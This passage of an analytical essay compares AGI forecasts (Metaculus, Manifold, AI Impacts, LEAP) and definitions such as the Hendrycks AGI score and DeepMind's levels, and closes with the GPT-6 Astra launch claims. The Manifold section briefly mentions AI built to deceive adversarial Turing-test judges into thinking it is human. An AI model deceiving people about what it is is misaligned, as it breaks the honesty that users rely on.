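The requirements are probably partly correlated. Better general models would help with all of them, and a chip shortage would slow progress on all of them, but better robot hands wouldn't help a system pass a Turing test. Someone would also have to organise the tests. If there were a 70% chance of that happening in time, the 2030 estimate that assumes independence would fall from 34% to about 24%.

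### How the medians moved

Both medians moved later during 2025. They have moved in the other direction since, though not at the same time.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| By 22 February 2025 | 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| About 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| About 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
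| Between mid-May and 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median date for general AI shifted later by about three and a half years between February and October 2025, then earlier by almost three years by the summer of 2026. Comparing only the first and last readings would hide most of this movement. The last readings predate Astra's release, so they don't include any reaction to it.

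Two past median forecasts for Metaculus's weakly general AI question have passed without the event. In 2023 the median was January 2026, according to The Decoder, and at another time it was 18 October 2025, as quoted on Manifold. In the summer of 2026 it was still more than a year away. A well-judged median should pass without the event about half the time, so this doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad. But models got much better over those years while the date kept moving later, which is what one would expect if the question is unresolved partly because nobody has run a required test.

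The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. On Metaculus in the summer of 2026, the middle half of the general AI forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A quarter of the probability fell after October 2036, nearly six years later than the median.

On the same page, the median forecast was that the first superintelligent AI would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, these forecasts put a machine far more intelligent than people before general AI, which has to chat for two hours and build a model Ferrari. Medians from different questions don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, some forecasters may think robotics and testing will take longer than the intelligence.

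### Manifold's wandering year

Manifold's market *AGI When?* seems to show a much bigger change of opinion. It forecasts the year when a system will exist that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The expected year is 2032 in a copy of the market saved in December 2025 and 2046 in one saved in May 2026. The prices on a saved page don't always date from the day it was saved, so this 14-year shift may not have happened over those five months.

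The copy of the Manifold market that gives 2032 as the expected year shows 650,000 units of play money traded, while a copy from about April 2025 shows 970,000. The total traded in a market can only rise, so the 2032 copy must be older. The copy that gives 2046 lacks comments that traders had posted by February 2026, so it is probably older than that. In the most likely order, the expected year was 2032, then 2031 in April 2025, 2034 in about May 2025, 2046 sometime later, and 2036 or 2038 in February or March 2026.

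The headline year jumped to 2046 and back partly because it is a mean, not a median. One trader noticed that the years 2025 to 2029 had a combined probability of 62% when the headline was 2031. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Moving ten percentage points from 2029 to 2049 makes the headline two years later, even if the median stays the same.

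That can't be the full explanation, because 2046 is extreme even for a mean. If 20% of the probability had been on 2030 or earlier, the mean could not have been higher than about 2045. Nearly all the money must have been on late years. A few trades in a market that few people were watching seem much more likely than a real change of opinion on that scale, followed by a recovery of eight to ten years. An early commenter had complained that a single player could move the expected year if nobody was ready to push it back, and that 2043 cost three times as much as the years on either side.

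The forecast year probably also moved later because traders doubted that anyone would build a sufficiently deceptive model, even though the market's wording requires only that a capable system exist. One trader who sold in early 2026 for this reason called AGI a completely separate matter. A later forecast year can therefore mean that traders expect slower progress or that they expect chatbots to be honest.

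### A question about one person's opinion

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute used Nick Bostrom's judgment instead of a list of tasks. It asked participants when Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The participants were experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions.

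| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

All three groups put the median after 2050, decades later than Metaculus does now. The difference can't be due only to the wording, since the XPT forecasts predate ChatGPT and most of the progress that moved other people's estimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. These were different forecasts, but his result is a reason not to rely heavily on the 1% for 2030.

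Relying on Bostrom's judgment keeps a forgotten Atari game from blocking the answer, but it leaves the standard unstated. He might require a machine that can do any office job, or one that can do original science, so participants had to predict his standard as well as the technology.

### What a combined date says about each reading

The general AI date is a late estimate of when a system will pass an imitation test. The question can't resolve until a system passes the two-hour Turing test, but that might happen years before a robot finishes the model car. In October 2025, the median date for the Turing test with expert judges was about four years earlier than the median for general AI. That order makes sense, although the two questions use different Turing tests and had different groups of forecasters.

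The same date is harder to interpret as a date for broad competence. It could be too early, because no task takes longer than building a model kit, and none requires a machine to learn a job over several weeks or keep a payroll correct for a month. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, though only seven people had traded. The date could also be too late, because a system that did every desk job as well as current staff could not resolve the question without a robot that could assemble the model Ferrari.

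## Surveys that ask AI researchers about tasks and about occupations

Anyone can answer a question on Metaculus, but AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who publish AI research. It asks them when machines will do better than human workers. In October 2023 it worded this question in two ways that mean almost the same thing. The median answer was 2047 for one wording and 2116 for the other.

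### Who took part

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues, including the NeurIPS conference. They had 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Respondents could claim $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views on AI's dangers.

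A response rate of 15% leaves room for bias, though it is respectable for such a large survey. Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025) mentions another large survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4%. The team also looked up some of the people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were slightly less likely to reply. Those who did reply expected machines to outdo people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

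### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The task question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question was about "full automation of labor", which exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work "better and more cheaply" than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

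AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. The gap is therefore very unlikely to come from differences between the two groups.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were closer, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

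Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may account for some of the gap, but it can't explain much. The task group gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the occupation group reached only 20% in about 2051, according to a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondents would have to think a major disruption at least 60% likely by then to bring 50% down to 20%, even if a disruption always prevented full automation.

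The earlier questions probably mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for that too. So they had just been thinking about the hardest case when they reached the main question. "Every task" also depends on the hardest case, but respondents who got the task question weren't asked to identify it.

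The survey's other answers suggest that respondents didn't take "every task" literally. They expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 2050, three years after they expected it to be able to do every task, which should include mathematics.

The focus on the last job can't be the whole explanation either, because the dates for surgeons and AI researchers were also later than 2047. Asking about even one job seems to produce later dates than asking about all tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, suggest that people may think of physical work when they imagine a job but not when they imagine a task. Respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. Physical work might explain the date for surgeons, but AI researchers mostly work at computers and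 their date was later still. Respondents may have found it easier to think of obstacles in work they knew well. When they named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category.

Commentators disagree about how to treat the two dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the contrast makes no sense, that researchers were probably thinking more clearly about tasks, and that 2116 is useful only for comparison with other rounds. Another survey result supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they joined it, and at that pace the median area would get there in 19 years, or about 2042. But the task group's date for mathematics suggests that they weren't thinking very clearly either. Adamczewski combines the two groups and gets a median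 of 2073, which avoids choosing the more convenient answer but averages two inconsistent sets of answers.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of each question. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within three set periods (the fixed-years format). Adamczewski lists the median answers:

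| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers who had to name a year (the fixed-probabilities format) typically gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 20 years. Those who had to give a probability for the same 20 years (the fixed-years format) typically said 30%. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2040 in the fixed-probabilities format and by 2057 in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. The dates for occupations were much later in both formats.

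The published dates also don't represent the typical respondent's forecast. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2060 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so 2060 becomes the median date even though neither researcher thinks the chances are even.

Something similar happened with occupations. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for full automation by 2080 and by 2100, while another large group gave probabilities near 100%. The 2116 date is roughly when the average of these probabilities reaches 50%. In his reconstruction, the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because so many respondents put full automation centuries away or said it would never happen.

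### How far the dates moved between rounds

AI Impacts had asked both questions in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which surveyed authors at two conferences and had a response rate of 21%. The 2022 round surveyed authors at the same two conferences.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
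| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new venues in the 2023 sample don't explain the change, because authors from the original two conferences gave almost the same date for tasks as the full sample.

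The date for tasks moved by 13 years in little more than a year, which is a big change of opinion but less than the 17 years between the two formats in 2023. The date for occupations moved by 48 years, still less than the smallest gap between the two wordings. Anyone who compares a task date from one survey with an occupation date from another could easily think researchers had changed their minds when only the wording differed.

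The forecasts for specific abilities moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the predicted dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their estimates of what it would be able to do next.

### A higher bar than an ordinary adult

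Neither question involves imitation, but one of the survey's narrower tasks does. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist. That is about two decades before the date they gave for AI being able to do every task.

Both standards are also much harder to meet than matching an ordinary adult, because they compare the machine with the people who do the work. It would have to perform surgery better than surgeons, not just as well, and at a lower cost. A system that kept a company's books perfectly but cost twice as much as a bookkeeper would fail.

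Other surveys have used different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That definition allows for some tasks that machines can't do and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Grace wrote at the end of October 2025 that its results were coming soon, and the 2023 round still seems to be the latest with published dates.

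The most detailed newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

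- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

LEAP's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' task standard because it leaves out physical work, allows the machine to fail at some tasks, and lets the machine cost more than a person. It may be harder in one way, because the machine has to beat a very good professional, whereas AI Impacts never said how good its "human workers" were.

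The panel's median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These years look close to the AI Impacts date of 2047, but they answer a different question. LEAP first asked for the chance that most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. To get the overall chance by a given year, we have to multiply by 0.8:

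| By | Chance if most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, perhaps around 2057. This is only a rough estimate, because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers and may not match any one expert's view. Even so, LEAP's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts task group gave in 2023, though LEAP's standard is easier in most respects. LEAP includes many people who don't do AI research, and it asks when a majority of the panel will agree that a system qualifies, which might happen years after one first does, so the later date doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance by 2033 on a question that requires a system to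 pass a Turing test and build a model car.

Questions about what a panel will say are also easy to misreport. An early LEAP round asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average forecast was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

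### What a survey median says about broad competence

A machine that did every task better than the people paid to do it would also match an ordinary adult across most kinds of work. So a researcher who sees a 50% chance of such a machine by 2047 should see at least a 50% chance of AI matching an ordinary adult by then. The AI Impacts dates are therefore upper bounds on when these researchers should expect AI to reach the ordinary adult's level. AI could reach that level decades earlier without proving the researchers wrong.

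The dates also don't show when AI will start to matter. In the 2026 LEAP round, experts gave on average a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so they think AI could transform society well before it meets their definition.

There are also reasons to doubt the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so we can't check how well calibrated the experts are. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey hadn't studied the question closely, and only 7.6% said they had given it "a great deal" of thought. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked only for "current best guesses".

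We can check some shorter forecasts, and they suggest that experts have been too cautious. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts what length of software task, measured in human expert time, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. This fits Todd's finding that AI experts underestimated recent progress, but we can't infer from an error of a few months on software tasks how many years to take off a forecast for all human work.

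Comparisons between rounds are more reliable because the wording stays the same, so the 2022 and 2023 surveys are good evidence that AI researchers came to expect these machines much sooner. Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year as the forecast. When he combines the two wordings, the median respondent gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter giving less than a 1% chance and another quarter giving more than 60%.

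## A score built from tests of human cognitive abilities

The AI Impacts surveys compare machines with the people paid to do each job. Psychologists usually compare people by testing separate mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning. In October 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, proposed doing the same with machines. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Each system gets a score from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI.

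Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts asked researchers about something close to this, so the dates in its survey aren't forecasts of when an AI will score 100%.

### The ten abilities

The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers developed over more than a century by giving people many different mental tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, so both tests probably draw on the same broad ability. The theory puts narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones above them, and a general factor called g at the top. This factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on other kinds too. Most major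 IQ tests now follow the theory, and one of its main developers, Kevin McGrew, co-authored the AGI definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score. The table gives a sample task for each ability and the points out of ten that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
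| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying six bags of nine | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
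| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These are task descriptions with examples, not a fixed exam. Anyone can test and score a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

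### A jagged profile

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nearly full marks for general knowledge. It scored zero for long-term memory storage. It couldn't learn something new, such as a user's preferred format for a balance sheet, and still apply it days later. Its next lowest score was for speed. It read, wrote and did simple sums quickly but was slow with images and sound.

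Researchers call an AI's profile jagged when its abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a 2023 field experiment with management consultants found that AI improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, which the study called a "jagged technological frontier". Performance can also be uneven within a single ability. A model may answer one question correctly and get a very similar one wrong, so a score of 7 out of 10 for reasoning doesn't show which problems it will solve.

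*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jaggedness to missing abilities, including metacognition, the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking. A student who gets a D can decide to work harder, whereas an AI agent may keep using a failing method despite plenty of feedback. Metacognition has no category of its own in the AGI score. If its absence causes many of the failures, a system could score well on the ten abilities and still behave unpredictably.

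GPT-5's 57% is now an old result, but there seem to be no published scores for any model released in 2026. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, gives the same totals for those two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original scores in November. Today's best models would probably score higher than 57%, at least on reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but we can't know how much higher until one of them is graded.

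### The averaging problem

The total is an ordinary average, so a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. This matters little for people, since those who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, but it is a bigger problem for machines with uneven abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

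Other averages penalise weak abilities more heavily. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores using the generalised mean. If a system's scores on n abilities are s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, this is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

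Here are two invented systems with the same ordinary average:

| Type of average | Even system: 60% on all ten | Uneven system: 66% on nine, 6% on memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 60% | 52% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 60% | 33% |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 60% | 6% |

The most useful average depends on the work. The uneven system is slightly better than the even one at answering unrelated tax questions, where its poor memory hardly matters. But for someone who wants a payroll kept correct for a month, the 6% is the most important number, because the system will forget the corrections from the first week.

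Fourati averaged M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid picking one. By this measure, GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, which appears in some versions of the results, but the one-point difference from other versions hardly matters.

Fourati's handling of zeros matters more. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one in a million. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of the true 0%. His 24% also depends on the replacement value. It would be about 22% with a true zero, and about 36% if he had treated the lowest detectable ability as 1%. Fourati calls 24% an upper bound because the ten scores are averages that hide weaknesses, but a different replacement value could easily raise the result above it.

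He also argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because those percentages are shares of puzzles solved and would change if the puzzles were harder or easier.

Fourati's measure shows how much can depend on one ability. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but its score on his measure would more than double, from 24% to about 55%. A forecaster using his measure should therefore expect long periods of little change and then a jump when somebody fixes the worst weakness.

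### Google DeepMind's two schemes

Google DeepMind has proposed two schemes that avoid a single total. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out the first, usually known as "Levels of AGI". It separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task, from generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do. Above the lowest level of AI, "Emerging", the performance levels compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill:

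| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
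| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it as Emerging overall. They think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people had meant by AGI.

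Morris and colleagues don't say how many tasks count as "most". They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people aren't consistently good at everything. They don't propose a set of tests, so nobody can use the levels to settle a forecast without first choosing the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that Google DeepMind has no formal procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two categories of narrow and general with their five steps, because many systems fall between them.

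The second scheme is closer to the AGI score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

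To test a system, evaluators would give it a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier schemes lack robust comparisons with human performance. This is a fair criticism of the AGI score, which has no published result for well-educated adults. Many such adults would probably score below 100%. One sample question asks for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree.

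A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would be a better all-rounder than most people, because far fewer than half of people would do so. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system matches at least half of the people in the sample, which is true of each faculty separately.

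The scheme has no results for real systems yet. Burnell and colleagues plot three hypothetical profiles and say that good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced the scheme in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly also launched a public competition to build the missing tests (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026).

### Do human tests work on machines?

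A test can measure one thing in people and another in machines. When a person repeats a list of numbers backwards, psychologists learn something about the limited memory that the person also uses to reason and follow a conversation. A few lines of code can reverse a list of any length, but we learn nothing from this about what else the code can do. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers, and said researchers should check their validity before using them.

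Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions, which helps to catch a model that has memorised the answers. They also use several tasks for each ability and don't treat success on the examples as proof that a system has mastered the task. But a model could pass many fresh questions of the same kind and still fail at the work those questions are supposed to represent. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a system that does well on legal questions when the test supplies the relevant text. The system may be able to reason about law in general, or it may only be able to answer legal questions from supplied text. The difference appears only when a lawyer asks it to find the current law and write a memo.

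The best answer would be evidence that the scores predict how well machines do real tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long jobs, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. Until then, a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A system that can't recall yesterday's instructions clearly lacks something an office job requires, but one that can recall them might still be bad at the job.

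### Search and notes in place of memory

Users can partly get around a model's poor memory by pasting weeks of documents into one very long conversation, or by letting the model search the web or a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. Long conversations are expensive to run, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to jobs that take weeks. A search tool can find facts in a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't think it can replace a memory that keeps learning from private experience.

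Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this creates problems. A model's measured intelligence would depend on its harness, the software that gives it a task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. And if a system can look up a historical date online, a question about the date no longer tests its memory. They suggest at least giving people in the comparison group the same tools.

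This choice could change a score considerably. If GPT-5 got full marks for memory storage by using notes, and another four points because search stopped it from making things up, its total would rise from 57% to 71% with no change to the model.

It seems right to count a system's tools when forecasting useful work. An employer doesn't care whether a payroll system stores a correction in its model or in a file, as long as it applies the correction next month without a reminder. But the file may not be enough, because the system also has to recognize that the correction is worth saving, find it at the right moment and work out which later cases it covers. A fair test would let the system keep notes and then check its work weeks later.

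### Equal weights and no body

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights wouldn't affect GPT-5's total much. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. If memory storage and retrieval counted as one ability, as in an older list of McGrew's, GPT-5 would score 61%. Fourati's use of a different type of average changes the total much more than either.

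The weights within each ability are harder to defend. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as judging simple musical patterns or moving a mouse pointer quickly. A system that could do everything except plan would score 99%, but it couldn't do most jobs that take longer than an afternoon.

The score leaves out bodily skill. McGrew's list has sixteen broad abilities, including touch, smell, movement and physical coordination, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They don't apply this rule strictly, since the score includes reaction times and the sound of a synthetic voice. Morris and colleagues also think AGI shouldn't require physical skill, though they think such skill makes a system more general and accept that a machine may need a body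 to learn some kinds of thinking. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their list but leave touch and smell for later versions.

Leaving out physical skills makes sense for someone who wants to know when AI could do office work. It also means a system could score 100% years before any robot builds the model Ferrari that Metaculus's general AI question requires.

### Forecasting a score of 100%

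A forecast that AI will score 100% by 2030 is very different from a forecast that it will pass a Turing test by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its fifteen-minute games with a persona despite scoring zero for memory storage, because a short chat doesn't test whether it remembers earlier conversations. Even the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet would fit into a single conversation, so a model could reread everything the judge had typed. A judge would have to come back days later to test whether the model had stored anything.

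A system could also reach 100% and fail a Turing test. The AGI score gives points for speed and wide knowledge, which a machine has to hide to pass for human. The score also covers the sound of the machine's voice, which a typed test doesn't measure.

The type of average doesn't affect a forecast of when a system will score exactly 100%. A system can earn at most ten points for each of the ten abilities, so it reaches 100% only with full marks on all of them, and then every type of average is 100%. The date therefore depends on when the last weakness disappears, as it does for Metaculus's combined questions. A score of 90% is much easier to reach, because a system could get it without any long-term memory storage.

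Extending the trend in the total score is risky. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve between the two models, so extending their trends would give no date. The 2029 date depends on progress shifting to these abilities once there are no more points to gain in mathematics and reading. That may well happen, since companies have a strong reason to fix whatever stops their systems from doing longer jobs, but two scores aren't enough to predict when.

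Anyone who turned the score into a forecasting question would also have to name a grader, decide which tools to allow and set the length of the memory tests. A lenient grader could give full marks both to a system that remembers a grocery list until the evening and to one that remembers a client's preferences for a year, though the second might arrive much later.

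## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as AGI Society pointed out the following week. So nobody can check their claim as it stands, but we can compare Astra's results with standards that others have written down.

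### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was more hesitant than the headlines suggested. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. According to StudioMeyer, when a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it "a mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a claim about people's opinions, like Kurzweil's prediction that everyone will accept AGI by 2029, so a poll could test it.

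He came closest to giving a criterion when he pointed to computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought this could count as the start of the AGI era, though he also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces. Computer use widens the range of work a model can attempt, because an AI can operate many programs only through the screen, but it isn't a measure of how well the model does that work.

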